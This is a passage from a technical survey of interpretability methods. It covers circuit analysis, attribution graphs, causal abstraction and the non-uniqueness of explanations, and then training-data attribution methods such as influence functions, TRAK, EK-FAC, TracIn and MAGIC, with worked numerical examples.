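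In the small network at x = 1, with zero ablation, {a} and {b} each have a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, while the pair {a, b} scores 1 on both. An automatic search that deletes every part it can do without reports either {a} or {b}, depending on which it tries to delete first, as with the sufficient reasons for Ruth's refusal.

Something similar happens in real models. The company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". To find out how many neurons such a change requires, Yavuz tested three smaller models on questions with an intermediate step. One example asks for the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower, where the intermediate answer is France and the final answer is Paris. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a question about the intermediate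 step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Patching all 12 changed the answer, but usually so did patching any of several smaller subsets. The smallest that worked had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer. This was more common when the model had only a slight preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a strong one (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and strong after seeing some of the results. Patching in activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is due to disruption alone.

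The results also depend on the size of the parts that make up a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks change little from one example of a task to the next, but are largely the same as the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example.

Circuits with different structures can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which a model sees A B C D … A B C and has to continue with D. They ran an automatic circuit search on five Pythia models (a family of open language models), using tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed control, three times each. The 75 resulting circuits differed in structure, but circuits for one band worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model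 the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. As a check, the researchers trained small networks that used different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and finds circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. Whether two circuits amount to the same explanation therefore has to be tested case by case.

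### Attribution graphs

Neurons make awkward variables because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, therefore replace the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a second network that learns to reproduce the blocks' outputs from a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a hundred or so are active for any one token. People can often say what a feature responds to. The researchers then draw an attribution graph for one output on one prompt:

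1. They run the model on the prompt and record the active features.
2. For each layer and token, they add an error node that makes up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one, so that the final output matches exactly.
3. They freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation factors at their actual values. The input to each feature is then a plain sum over earlier nodes, and each term of the sum is one edge of the graph:

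> input to feature t = sum over earlier nodes s of (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

4. They prune the graph. Their default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained.

The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from those to features that promote "DAG".

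The error nodes feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, and nobody can say what they represent. Two scores measure how much of the graph's influence comes from elsewhere. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature, and this feature gets 80% of its input from the prompt, with error nodes supplying the rest. Completeness is then 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

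On a prompt that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. Transcoders have improved somewhat since then. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reports scores of 0.902 and 0.617 over 100 prompts, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 0.95 and 0.8 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These figures come from different models and prompts, so they can't be used to rank the transcoders, but in all of them between a fifth and two fifths of the influence on the output starts at error nodes.

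Despite these averages, tracing fails completely on some prompts. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters and the model refused, almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The output also depends heavily on the error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the transcoder without them on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, the most likely next token matched the original model's in only half the cases. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related method in which removing the error nodes severely disrupts the model.

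The scores also overstate how much the graphs explain, because the graphs take the attention patterns as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". For the same reason, the graph for a multiple-choice question doesn't show how the model picks out the right option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of features.

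A transcoder can match the model's activations while computing them differently, so the edges of an attribution graph are hypotheses until someone tests them on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model, and the graph's predicted effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured ones. Interventions in the graph's version of the model and in the original had similar effects one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. An attribution graph is therefore good evidence for a short step that an experiment has confirmed, but weaker evidence for a long chain of steps.

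### Matching a network with an algorithm

A circuit says where a computation happens. To say what it computes, researchers compare the network with a simpler procedure, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third". Causal abstraction defines when the network carries out that procedure. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, state the definition for a network L and an algorithm H, both written as causal models. An alignment assigns to each variable X of the algorithm its own set of network variables, Π_X, and a function π_X that converts their values into a value of X. The sets may not overlap. Together, the functions translate any state of the network into a state of the algorithm. Call this translation τ, and let ω(i) be the intervention on the algorithm that corresponds to the intervention i on the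 network. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every input and every intervention i that has a counterpart,

> τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i)

So intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening.

Researchers can't try every intervention, so they mostly use interchange interventions, which run the model on a base input b but give one variable the value it has on a source input s. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs on which network and algorithm agree:

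> IIA = share of pairs (b, s) where L(b, with Π_X as on s) = H(b, with X as on s)

Suppose the algorithm computes P = X + Y and then outputs P + Z. The network has hidden units h1 = X + Y and h2 = Z, and outputs h1 + h2. We align P with h1 and take the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, P takes its source value, 4 + 5 = 9, and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, h1 also becomes 9, and the output is 12. The two outputs agree for every pair of base and source inputs, so the IIA is 1.

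Another network has h1 = X and h2 = Y + Z. It also gives the right sum for every input, but if we align P with its h1, the same intervention gives 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 12. The outputs match only when Y is the same in base and source. If each number is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, the IIA is 0.1. Interventions can therefore distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input.

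In larger networks, a variable is usually spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the activations that lines the variable up with a few of the new axes. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and applied this method at each of its 12 layers. They could locate the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the complete sum at layer 11. In between, P = X + Y fitted better than X + Z or Y + Z, but none of the three fitted perfectly, and the accuracies changed gradually from layer to layer. The network seems to hold different partial sums for different inputs. Pîslar and colleagues therefore apply an algorithm only to the inputs where it fits, which raises the accuracy but leaves the other inputs unexplained.

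### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a perfect fit identifies the explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed from simpler logic gates in several ways, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

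The researchers first ran each of the network's circuits alone and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, and found 535.8 on average, or about 45,500 in all. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms fitted with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, in 159 different ways altogether. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

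Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, so models that have to do many things with their neurons may have fewer, but the decline stopped at four gates. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

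Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more drastic result. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires that. If the map from activations to algorithm variables can be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, with perfect IIA. The theorem assumes that:

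- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs never lead to the same activations in any layer;
- every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations then contain the whole input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's steps itself and set the activations to values that produce the required answer.

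The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and tested them on new examples. One task was to decide whether two comparisons have the same result: (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). On a small untrained network with random weights, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80%. Another task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Here the maps fitted an algorithm almost perfectly to untrained Pythia models. An untrained model doesn't carry out any algorithm for choosing between Juana and Kristi, so the map must have supplied it. A high IIA is therefore weak evidence unless the same kind of map fails on an untrained copy of the network.

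### Narrowing the choice

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, rotations came close to a perfect fit only after full training, when the model could do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found small recurrent networks that did. Rotations will miss any variables that a model does represent non-linearly.

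Rotations can also fit too much. Suppose that a network has the units

> h1 = X + Y + Z
>
> h2 = X + Y − Z

and outputs h1. It adds all three numbers in one step and ignores h2. Now align P = X + Y with the half-sum (h1 + h2)/2, and Z with the half-difference (h1 − h2)/2, which is a rotation apart from scale. On the base (1, 2, 3), both are 3. Raising the half-sum to 9, its value on the source (4, 5, 6), makes h1 = 9 + 3 = 12, exactly as the two-step algorithm requires. The IIA is 1 for an intermediate step that the network never uses, because the alignment takes X + Y from an idle unit and feeds it into a working one. Ablating h2 to 0 exposes the mistake. The network's ordinary outputs stay the same, but the intervention now gives 10.5. *Parasite Features* (2026) works out when linear maps can pick up spurious pathways like this and finds them in experiments, including one in which the gender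 of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Another reply is that whether an explanation must be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. If two separate groups of neurons can each change "Paris" to "France", someone who wants that change can use either group. This seems right for control, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to report which procedure led to a refusal, since two incompatible procedures can't both be the one the network used. For that purpose, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's activations and to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. In the network above, that would mean explaining what h2 does.

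In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose treating two explanations as equivalent if exactly the same networks implement them. They test whether two models share an algorithm without identifying it. For each model, they make variants by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. Then they check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. If both models run the same algorithm, this should happen about half the time. Their score, congruity, is 1 if it happens half the time and 0 if it always happens.

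They first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. If this holds more widely, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one with high congruity. But the test requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so someone who starts from the wrong circuit may compare the wrong variants.

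## Estimating the effect of individual training examples

Patching and circuit analysis show how a network's weights turn an input into an output, but not which training examples shaped those weights. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty, one may want to know which documents led it to that year. Retraining the model without each document in turn would take far too much computation, so training-data attribution estimates what the retrained model would output.

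### The influence function

Let every training example i have a number wi that multiplies its loss during training. With wi = 1 the example counts as usual, with wi = 0 it is absent, and with wi = 2 it counts double. To keep these numbers apart from the model's own weights, we call them example weights. If the procedure, the seed and the input stay fixed, the measurement depends only on them:

> f(w) = measurement of the model trained with example weights w

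The actual model is trained with every example weight equal to 1. The influence function is the slope of f with respect to one example's weight, measured when all the weights are 1. Removing example j lowers wj from 1 to 0, so the estimated change in f is minus the slope.

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to neural networks. The formula comes from a condition that holds wherever the loss is at its minimum. The gradient of the total loss, meaning its list of slopes for all the model's weights θ, is zero there:

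> w1·∇ℓ1(θ) + w2·∇ℓ2(θ) + … = 0

Here ∇ℓi is the gradient of the loss on example i. If wj rises slightly, example j pulls harder on the model's weights, which must move until the total is zero again:

> ∇ℓj(θ) + H·(change in θ per unit of wj) = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. It measures curvature, or how fast the slopes change as the weights move. Solving for the change in θ and multiplying by the gradient of the measurement, ∇φ, gives

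> influence of example j = −∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇ℓj

An example therefore has a large influence if its loss gradient is large, if changing the weights to reduce its loss raises the loss on the other examples only slightly, and if the measurement is sensitive to that change.

Suppose the model y = θx is fitted to the points (1,1) and (1,3) with squared loss. The total loss, (θ − 1)² + (θ − 3)², is lowest at θ = 2, so the output at x = 1 is 2. At θ = 2, the slope of the second point's loss is 2·(2 − 3) = −2, and the Hessian of the total loss is 2 + 2 = 4. The influence of the second point is therefore −(−2)/4 = 0.5, so the formula predicts that removing the point lowers the output by 0.5, to 1.5. Refitting the model without that point actually gives θ = 1, which fits the first point exactly and lowers the output by 1.

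The estimate is too small because f is curved. With an example weight of w2 on the second point, the best fit is

> θ = (1 + 3·w2)/(1 + w2)

The slope of this function is 0.5 at w2 = 1, but it rises to 2 as w2 falls to 0. The formula uses the slope at w2 = 1 to extrapolate linearly to w2 = 0.

The gap shrinks with more data. The formula uses the curvature of the whole dataset, including the removed point's contribution. In this example, that point contributes half the curvature, so the estimate is half the true effect. With n points at x = 1, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true effect, or 99% for a hundred points. However, a large dataset doesn't guarantee a good estimate for every example. If a thousand points lie at x = 1 and one lies at x = 100, the distant point contributes ten elevenths of the curvature, and the formula predicts only one eleventh of the effect of removing it. The formula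 could similarly underestimate the effect of removing the only document that mentions a rare name.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation relies on four assumptions:

- The loss has a unique minimum.
- The Hessian has an inverse.
- Training ran until it reached the minimum.
- The change in the example weight is small.

The two-weight model violates the first two assumptions. Its loss is 2(θ1 + θ2 − 2)², which stays the same if θ1 rises and θ2 falls by the same amount. Every entry of its Hessian is 4, so the Hessian has no inverse. Large networks also have many equally good minima, and engineers usually stop training before reaching any of them.

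The usual remedy has two parts. One replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation whose curvature is never negative for the common losses. The other adds a small number λ, called damping, along the diagonal, so that the matrix always has an inverse. The formula then always gives an answer, but it may no longer be an answer about retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the discrepancy between the two into five parts:

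- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from continuing to train the existing model.
- Damping acts like a penalty on moving away from the existing weights.
- If training stopped early, further training changes the model even when no example is missing.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- Programs solve for H⁻¹∇ℓj only approximately.

The first three parts dominated in every network Bae and colleagues tested, and the last two were at least ten times smaller in most of them. They conclude that influence functions instead accurately estimate how the trained model would change if one example were given less weight while the model stayed close to its existing parameters and predictions.

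This is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, but determining what the model would have output if a document had been left out of its training data requires considering retraining. Koh and Liang reported a good match with retraining for a small neural network, but they continued from the trained weights for 30,000 steps instead of starting again, so their comparison leaves out the first discrepancy.

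### Retraining on subsets

The most direct alternative is to retrain the model on a manageable number of random subsets of the training data. Datamodels, which Ilyas and other researchers introduced in 2022, are linear formulas fitted to the results. Each has one coefficient per training example and predicts the measurement from which examples were included. This is LIME's approach with training examples in place of input features, and it assumes that the effects of examples roughly add up.

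Data Shapley assigns each training example a Shapley value, calculated over examples added to the training set rather than features added to the input. Calculating this value exactly requires training a model on every subset of the training set, so in practice people estimate it from a sample of subsets.

The two points above have four subsets. If θ stays at its starting value of 0 when there are no data, the output at x = 1 is 0 with neither point, 1 with the first, 3 with the second and 2 with both. The second point raises the output by 3 when added to the empty set and by 1 when added to the first point, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. The first point raises the output by 1 when added to the empty set and lowers it by 1 when added to the second point, so its value is 0. A linear formula fitted with equal weight on all four subsets has these same two values as its coefficients.

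The second point has an influence of 0.5, an effect of 1 when removed, and a Shapley value of 2. The Shapley value is the largest because three quarters of it comes from a comparison with having no data. It seems a reasonable way to divide payment among the people who supplied the data, but it doesn't measure the effect of one of them withdrawing. Datamodels can estimate that effect more closely by using subsets that leave out only a small share of the data.

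### Approximating the curvature

A single layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, and its Hessian has about 256 trillion entries. K-FAC replaces the Hessian with two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. Together they have 32 million entries. EK-FAC also corrects the sizes of the curvatures, which requires another pass over the training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models. TRAK instead compresses every gradient with a random projection, computes the curvature of the compressed gradients, and averages the scores over several models or checkpoints. The simplest method of this kind, gradient similarity, ignores curvature and multiplies the two gradients directly.

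These methods take less computation per output when there are many outputs to explain, because a training example's gradient doesn't depend on the output and can be reused. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) aims to store these gradients compactly so that they needn't be recomputed for each output. According to *Traceprop* (2026), the preparation takes one or two extra passes over the training set, which is often more computation than the fine-tuning itself. *Traceprop* avoids these passes by saving compressed versions of the gradients computed during training, so it only helps people who plan for attribution before they train.

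H⁻¹ in the formula is symmetric, so when the measurement is the loss on an output, training on that output affects the loss on a training example as much as training on the example affects the loss on the output. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, therefore trained one copy of a model to make its own output slightly more likely and another to make it slightly less likely, then ranked training texts by how much their losses differed between the copies. When they removed the top-ranked texts and retrained from scratch, the loss on the output rose more than when they removed texts chosen by three other methods. This test covered only four outputs of a small model trained on books. The ranking also ignores the sign of the difference, so it doesn't separate texts that made the output more likely from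 those that made it less likely.

### Following the training path

Another approach is to follow the updates made during training, without reference to a minimum. After three steps, the two-weight model's output on (1,0) is 0.784. Example A raises this output at each step. But an increase at one step leaves a smaller shortfall for the next step to correct, so each later step reduces the effect of that increase to 60% of its previous size.

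| Step | Push from example A | Share that survives to the end | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1 | 0.072 |

The contributions add up to 0.216, the exact slope of the output with respect to A's weight. Retraining for three steps without A lowers the output by 0.296, to 0.488. The estimate is too low for the same reason as before, but the method still gives an estimate for a model where H⁻¹ doesn't exist. After a hundred steps, the slope and the true effect are both practically zero, because training on B alone for that long gives almost the same output as training on both examples.

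TracIn, an early method of this kind, adds up the pushes at saved checkpoints but ignores how much of each push remains after later training steps. With a checkpoint at every step, it would give 0.392 here. SGD-influence accounts for what remains (the middle column) by multiplying each push by (I − step size·H) for every later step.

SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent on small batches of examples. Most language models train with AdamW, an optimiser that uses running averages of past gradients to set a separate step size for each weight. Removing an example also changes these averages, which alters many later updates. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version of the formula for AdamW. They compared both versions with retraining, in which they left an example out of a single update and continued training from there. The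 table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects, which is 1 if both put the examples in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
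| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but it didn't make the estimates reliable. Nearly all the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate (the step size) and with the number of steps between an example's update and the end of training, so examples from early in a long run are the hardest to score. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of each example's error that needs no retraining. Its correlation with the measured error was 0.83 to 0.89, so users could use it to see which scores to distrust.

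### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom propose, computes the exact slope of f for every training example. It uses an algorithm called REPLAY from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which works backwards:

1. Compute the gradient of the measurement at the final weights.
2. Reload the model as it was one step earlier, along with the examples used in that step.
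3. Record how much each example's weight affected the measurement through that step.
4. Carry the gradient back through the step, and repeat from 2 until the start of training.

Step 4 fills in the middle column of example A's table from the bottom up, with the values 1, 0.6 and 0.36. REPLAY saves only a few of the intermediate models and recomputes the rest, because storing one for every step would take too much memory.

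To test a method like this, researchers mostly use the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. They remove many random subsets of the training data, say 1% each time, and retrain the model on what remains. For one output, the score is

> LDS = rank correlation, over the subsets, between predicted and actual measurements

They then average it over many outputs. The LDS compares only the order, so it doesn't penalise predictions that are all half the true size, as in the two-point example. It also gives little information about removing related examples together, because a random subset rarely contains many of them.

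Ilyas and Engstrom trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while those of the other two were off by orders of magnitude. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the random seed, which puts methods that predict the average over seeds at a disadvantage but is the right test for questions about one particular model. The scores fell when more data were removed, as expected of a linear estimate.

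MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the example weights changes the slopes of f only slightly. A slope is informative if doubling a small change in wj roughly doubles its effect. When the effect changes erratically, no method that adds up scores for single examples can predict it well. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. One can often find a smooth variant, or start the attribution after a few hundred steps, but the variant produces a different model, and a late start leaves out the examples used before it. MAGIC may therefore be unable to explain a model that somebody else has already trained with a standard procedure.

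The other obstacle is that explaining one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10 that was 15 minutes on one processor, but for a training run that cost $1 million, each explanation would cost $3–5 million. For a single output on CIFAR-10, TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC. Their running time hardly rises with the number of outputs, so they become faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 outputs.

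| Family | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on subsets (datamodels, Data Shapley) | For datamodels, that effects add up | Very many training runs |
| Curvature (TRAK, EK-FAC) | Training ended near a minimum | Passes over the training data, shared by all outputs |
| Training path (TracIn, SGD-influence) | The formula matches the optimiser, and effects stay small | Saved checkpoints or a record of the run |
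| Exact differentiation (MAGIC) | Training is smooth, and the change to the data is small | Three to five training runs per output |

### Explaining many outputs for less

MAGIC's scores for many outputs form a table with one row for each output and one column for each training example. A single backward run can compute either one row or a sum of rows, since the slope of a sum of outputs is the sum of their slopes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate the whole table from a few well-chosen combinations of rows. Each backward run needs an additional forward pass to measure how strongly every output's row overlaps with the combination just computed.

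They tried this on 500 outputs at a time, with 1% of the data removed. Their method SPELL is designed to maximise the LDS.

| | 50 backward runs | 100 backward runs | All 500 (MAGIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Small language model, children's stories | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |

A fifth of the computation thus gives about half the accuracy. Using the same 100 runs on 100 of the outputs and estimating the rest from them did worse, scoring 0.34 on the images and 0.41 on the stories. But predictions with an LDS of 0.5 are still much less accurate than MAGIC's near-perfect ones, and even 100 runs take several hundred times as much computation as training the model once.

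The other method, MAGE, is meant to reproduce the numbers in the table. With 100 runs on CIFAR-10, its error was only 16% of the table's overall size, yet its LDS was 0.34. Outputs with large scores dominate the overall error, whereas the LDS counts every output equally, so the error can be low even when most outputs are explained poorly.

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, takes a different approach and goes beyond straight lines. If v is the amount by which we reduce the second point's example weight in the two-point model, the output is

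> 2 − v/2 − v²/4 − v³/8 − …

Setting v = 1 removes the point. The first term after the 2 then gives the influence function's prediction, a fall of 0.5. Adding the second term gives 0.75, adding the third gives 0.875, and the whole series gives the true fall of 1.

A large dataset has far too many higher-order terms to store. Gunn's method instead runs training once for each of many random directions in the space of example weights, and records how the model's weights respond, including the higher-order terms. It can later use these records to estimate what any measurement would be with any small set of examples removed. The computation and storage needed grow roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error requires about four times as much of both.

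This guarantee holds only if the terms shrink fast enough, a condition Gunn calls stability. How fast they shrink determines how many examples one can remove. Gunn checked stability only on microgpt, a minimal language model, and it's unclear whether training at a realistic scale is stable. If it is, the method would avoid two of MAGIC's limitations: the need for a separate run for every output and the error from its straight-line approximation.

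### Choosing the loss and the tokens

For language models, the score also depends on how one computes the gradient of a document. The usual training loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare it with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

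> gradient of −log p = (1 − p) · gradient of the negative log-odds

If a model has learned a fact well and gives the fact's key word a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient for that word is 1% of the log-odds gradient. The words that state the fact then contribute very little, and averaging over a whole document reduces their contribution further.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so that they knew which documents had taught the model each answer. They also added distractor documents that resembled the question but didn't contain the answer. On one such dataset, with 50 documents per fact, gradient similarity found only 1% of the right documents. Using only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across methods and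 datasets, the two changes together raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

This is a large gain, but it comes from departing from the derivation, in which ∇ℓj is the gradient of the training loss. A near-zero gradient can be correct. In the two-weight model, example A's gradient is zero at the end of training, and removing A alone changes nothing. The log-odds may be better for finding where a model learned something than for predicting what removing one document would do. However, Yu and colleagues have some evidence on removal from another benchmark, where log-odds improved the results of retraining tests for TRAK, EK-FAC and gradient similarity by a factor of up to 4.9.

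### From fine-tuning to pretraining

MAGIC's result for Gemma-2B covers only the fine-tuning data, but language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the much longer first stage on general text. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to small language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. For a model with 86 million weights trained for 30,518 steps, nearly 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined, because the gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% at every step as it went back through training. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run, while ordinary 32-bit numbers only go up to about 10³⁸. Limiting the gradient's size made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, which is close to chance.

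Short stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues took a model with 152 million weights at four points in its training, trained it for 100 more steps from each, and scored only the text used in those steps. The LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. In the smaller model, extending the window to 400 steps reduced it to −0.08, though the batches were also smaller in that test. Changing the seed, batch size or optimiser produced almost unrelated rankings of the same text, with correlations of at most 0.09. Scoring a 100-step window can explain how a model changed during those steps, but the finished model's answer may depend on text from any of the thousands of other steps.

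Researchers have also tested whether the highest-scoring texts are relevant, which is easier than predicting the effect of removing them. For *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that showed some grammatical pattern or linked the two names in a fact. They then looked at which sentences scored highest for questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

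The results varied widely by type of example. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern in question. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, whereas BM25, a standard search formula that matches words, found only relevant sentences. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten contained both names. Many of the others were related, such as "The boy hurt his knee" for the reflexive, or a sentence about Paris that didn't mention France. These may well have influenced the model, but their effect is unknown because they weren't removed separately. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods tested, and gradient similarity was the weakest.

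The evidence is thinner for larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study that applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion weights. Documents that supported a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30–55% of cases, and nobody retrained the models to measure the effect of the high-scoring documents.

Using the scores to change pretraining has had mixed results. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Coalson and other researchers to make a model with 160 million weights less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents that most influenced toxic outputs reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Removal worked poorly partly because common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless documents also had high scores. The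 researchers then corrected for these and, instead of removing documents, penalised small clusters of high-scoring tokens during training. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion weights. The result is good evidence that those tokens mattered as a group, but it doesn't confirm the score of any single document. Matlin and colleagues also point out that removing a document, reweighting it and changing the mixture of data are different interventions, so an accurate estimate for one may be wrong for another.

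## Explaining outputs that depend on many training examples at once

Even a perfectly accurate score for one training example can miss the effect it has in combination with others. In the two-weight model, examples A and B each have zero influence on the output at the end of training, yet removing both changes the output from 1 to 0.

### Redundant examples and diluted ones

Examples A and B score zero because they are redundant, while example C scores zero because it is irrelevant with or without the others. A score of zero therefore doesn't distinguish a redundant example from an irrelevant one.

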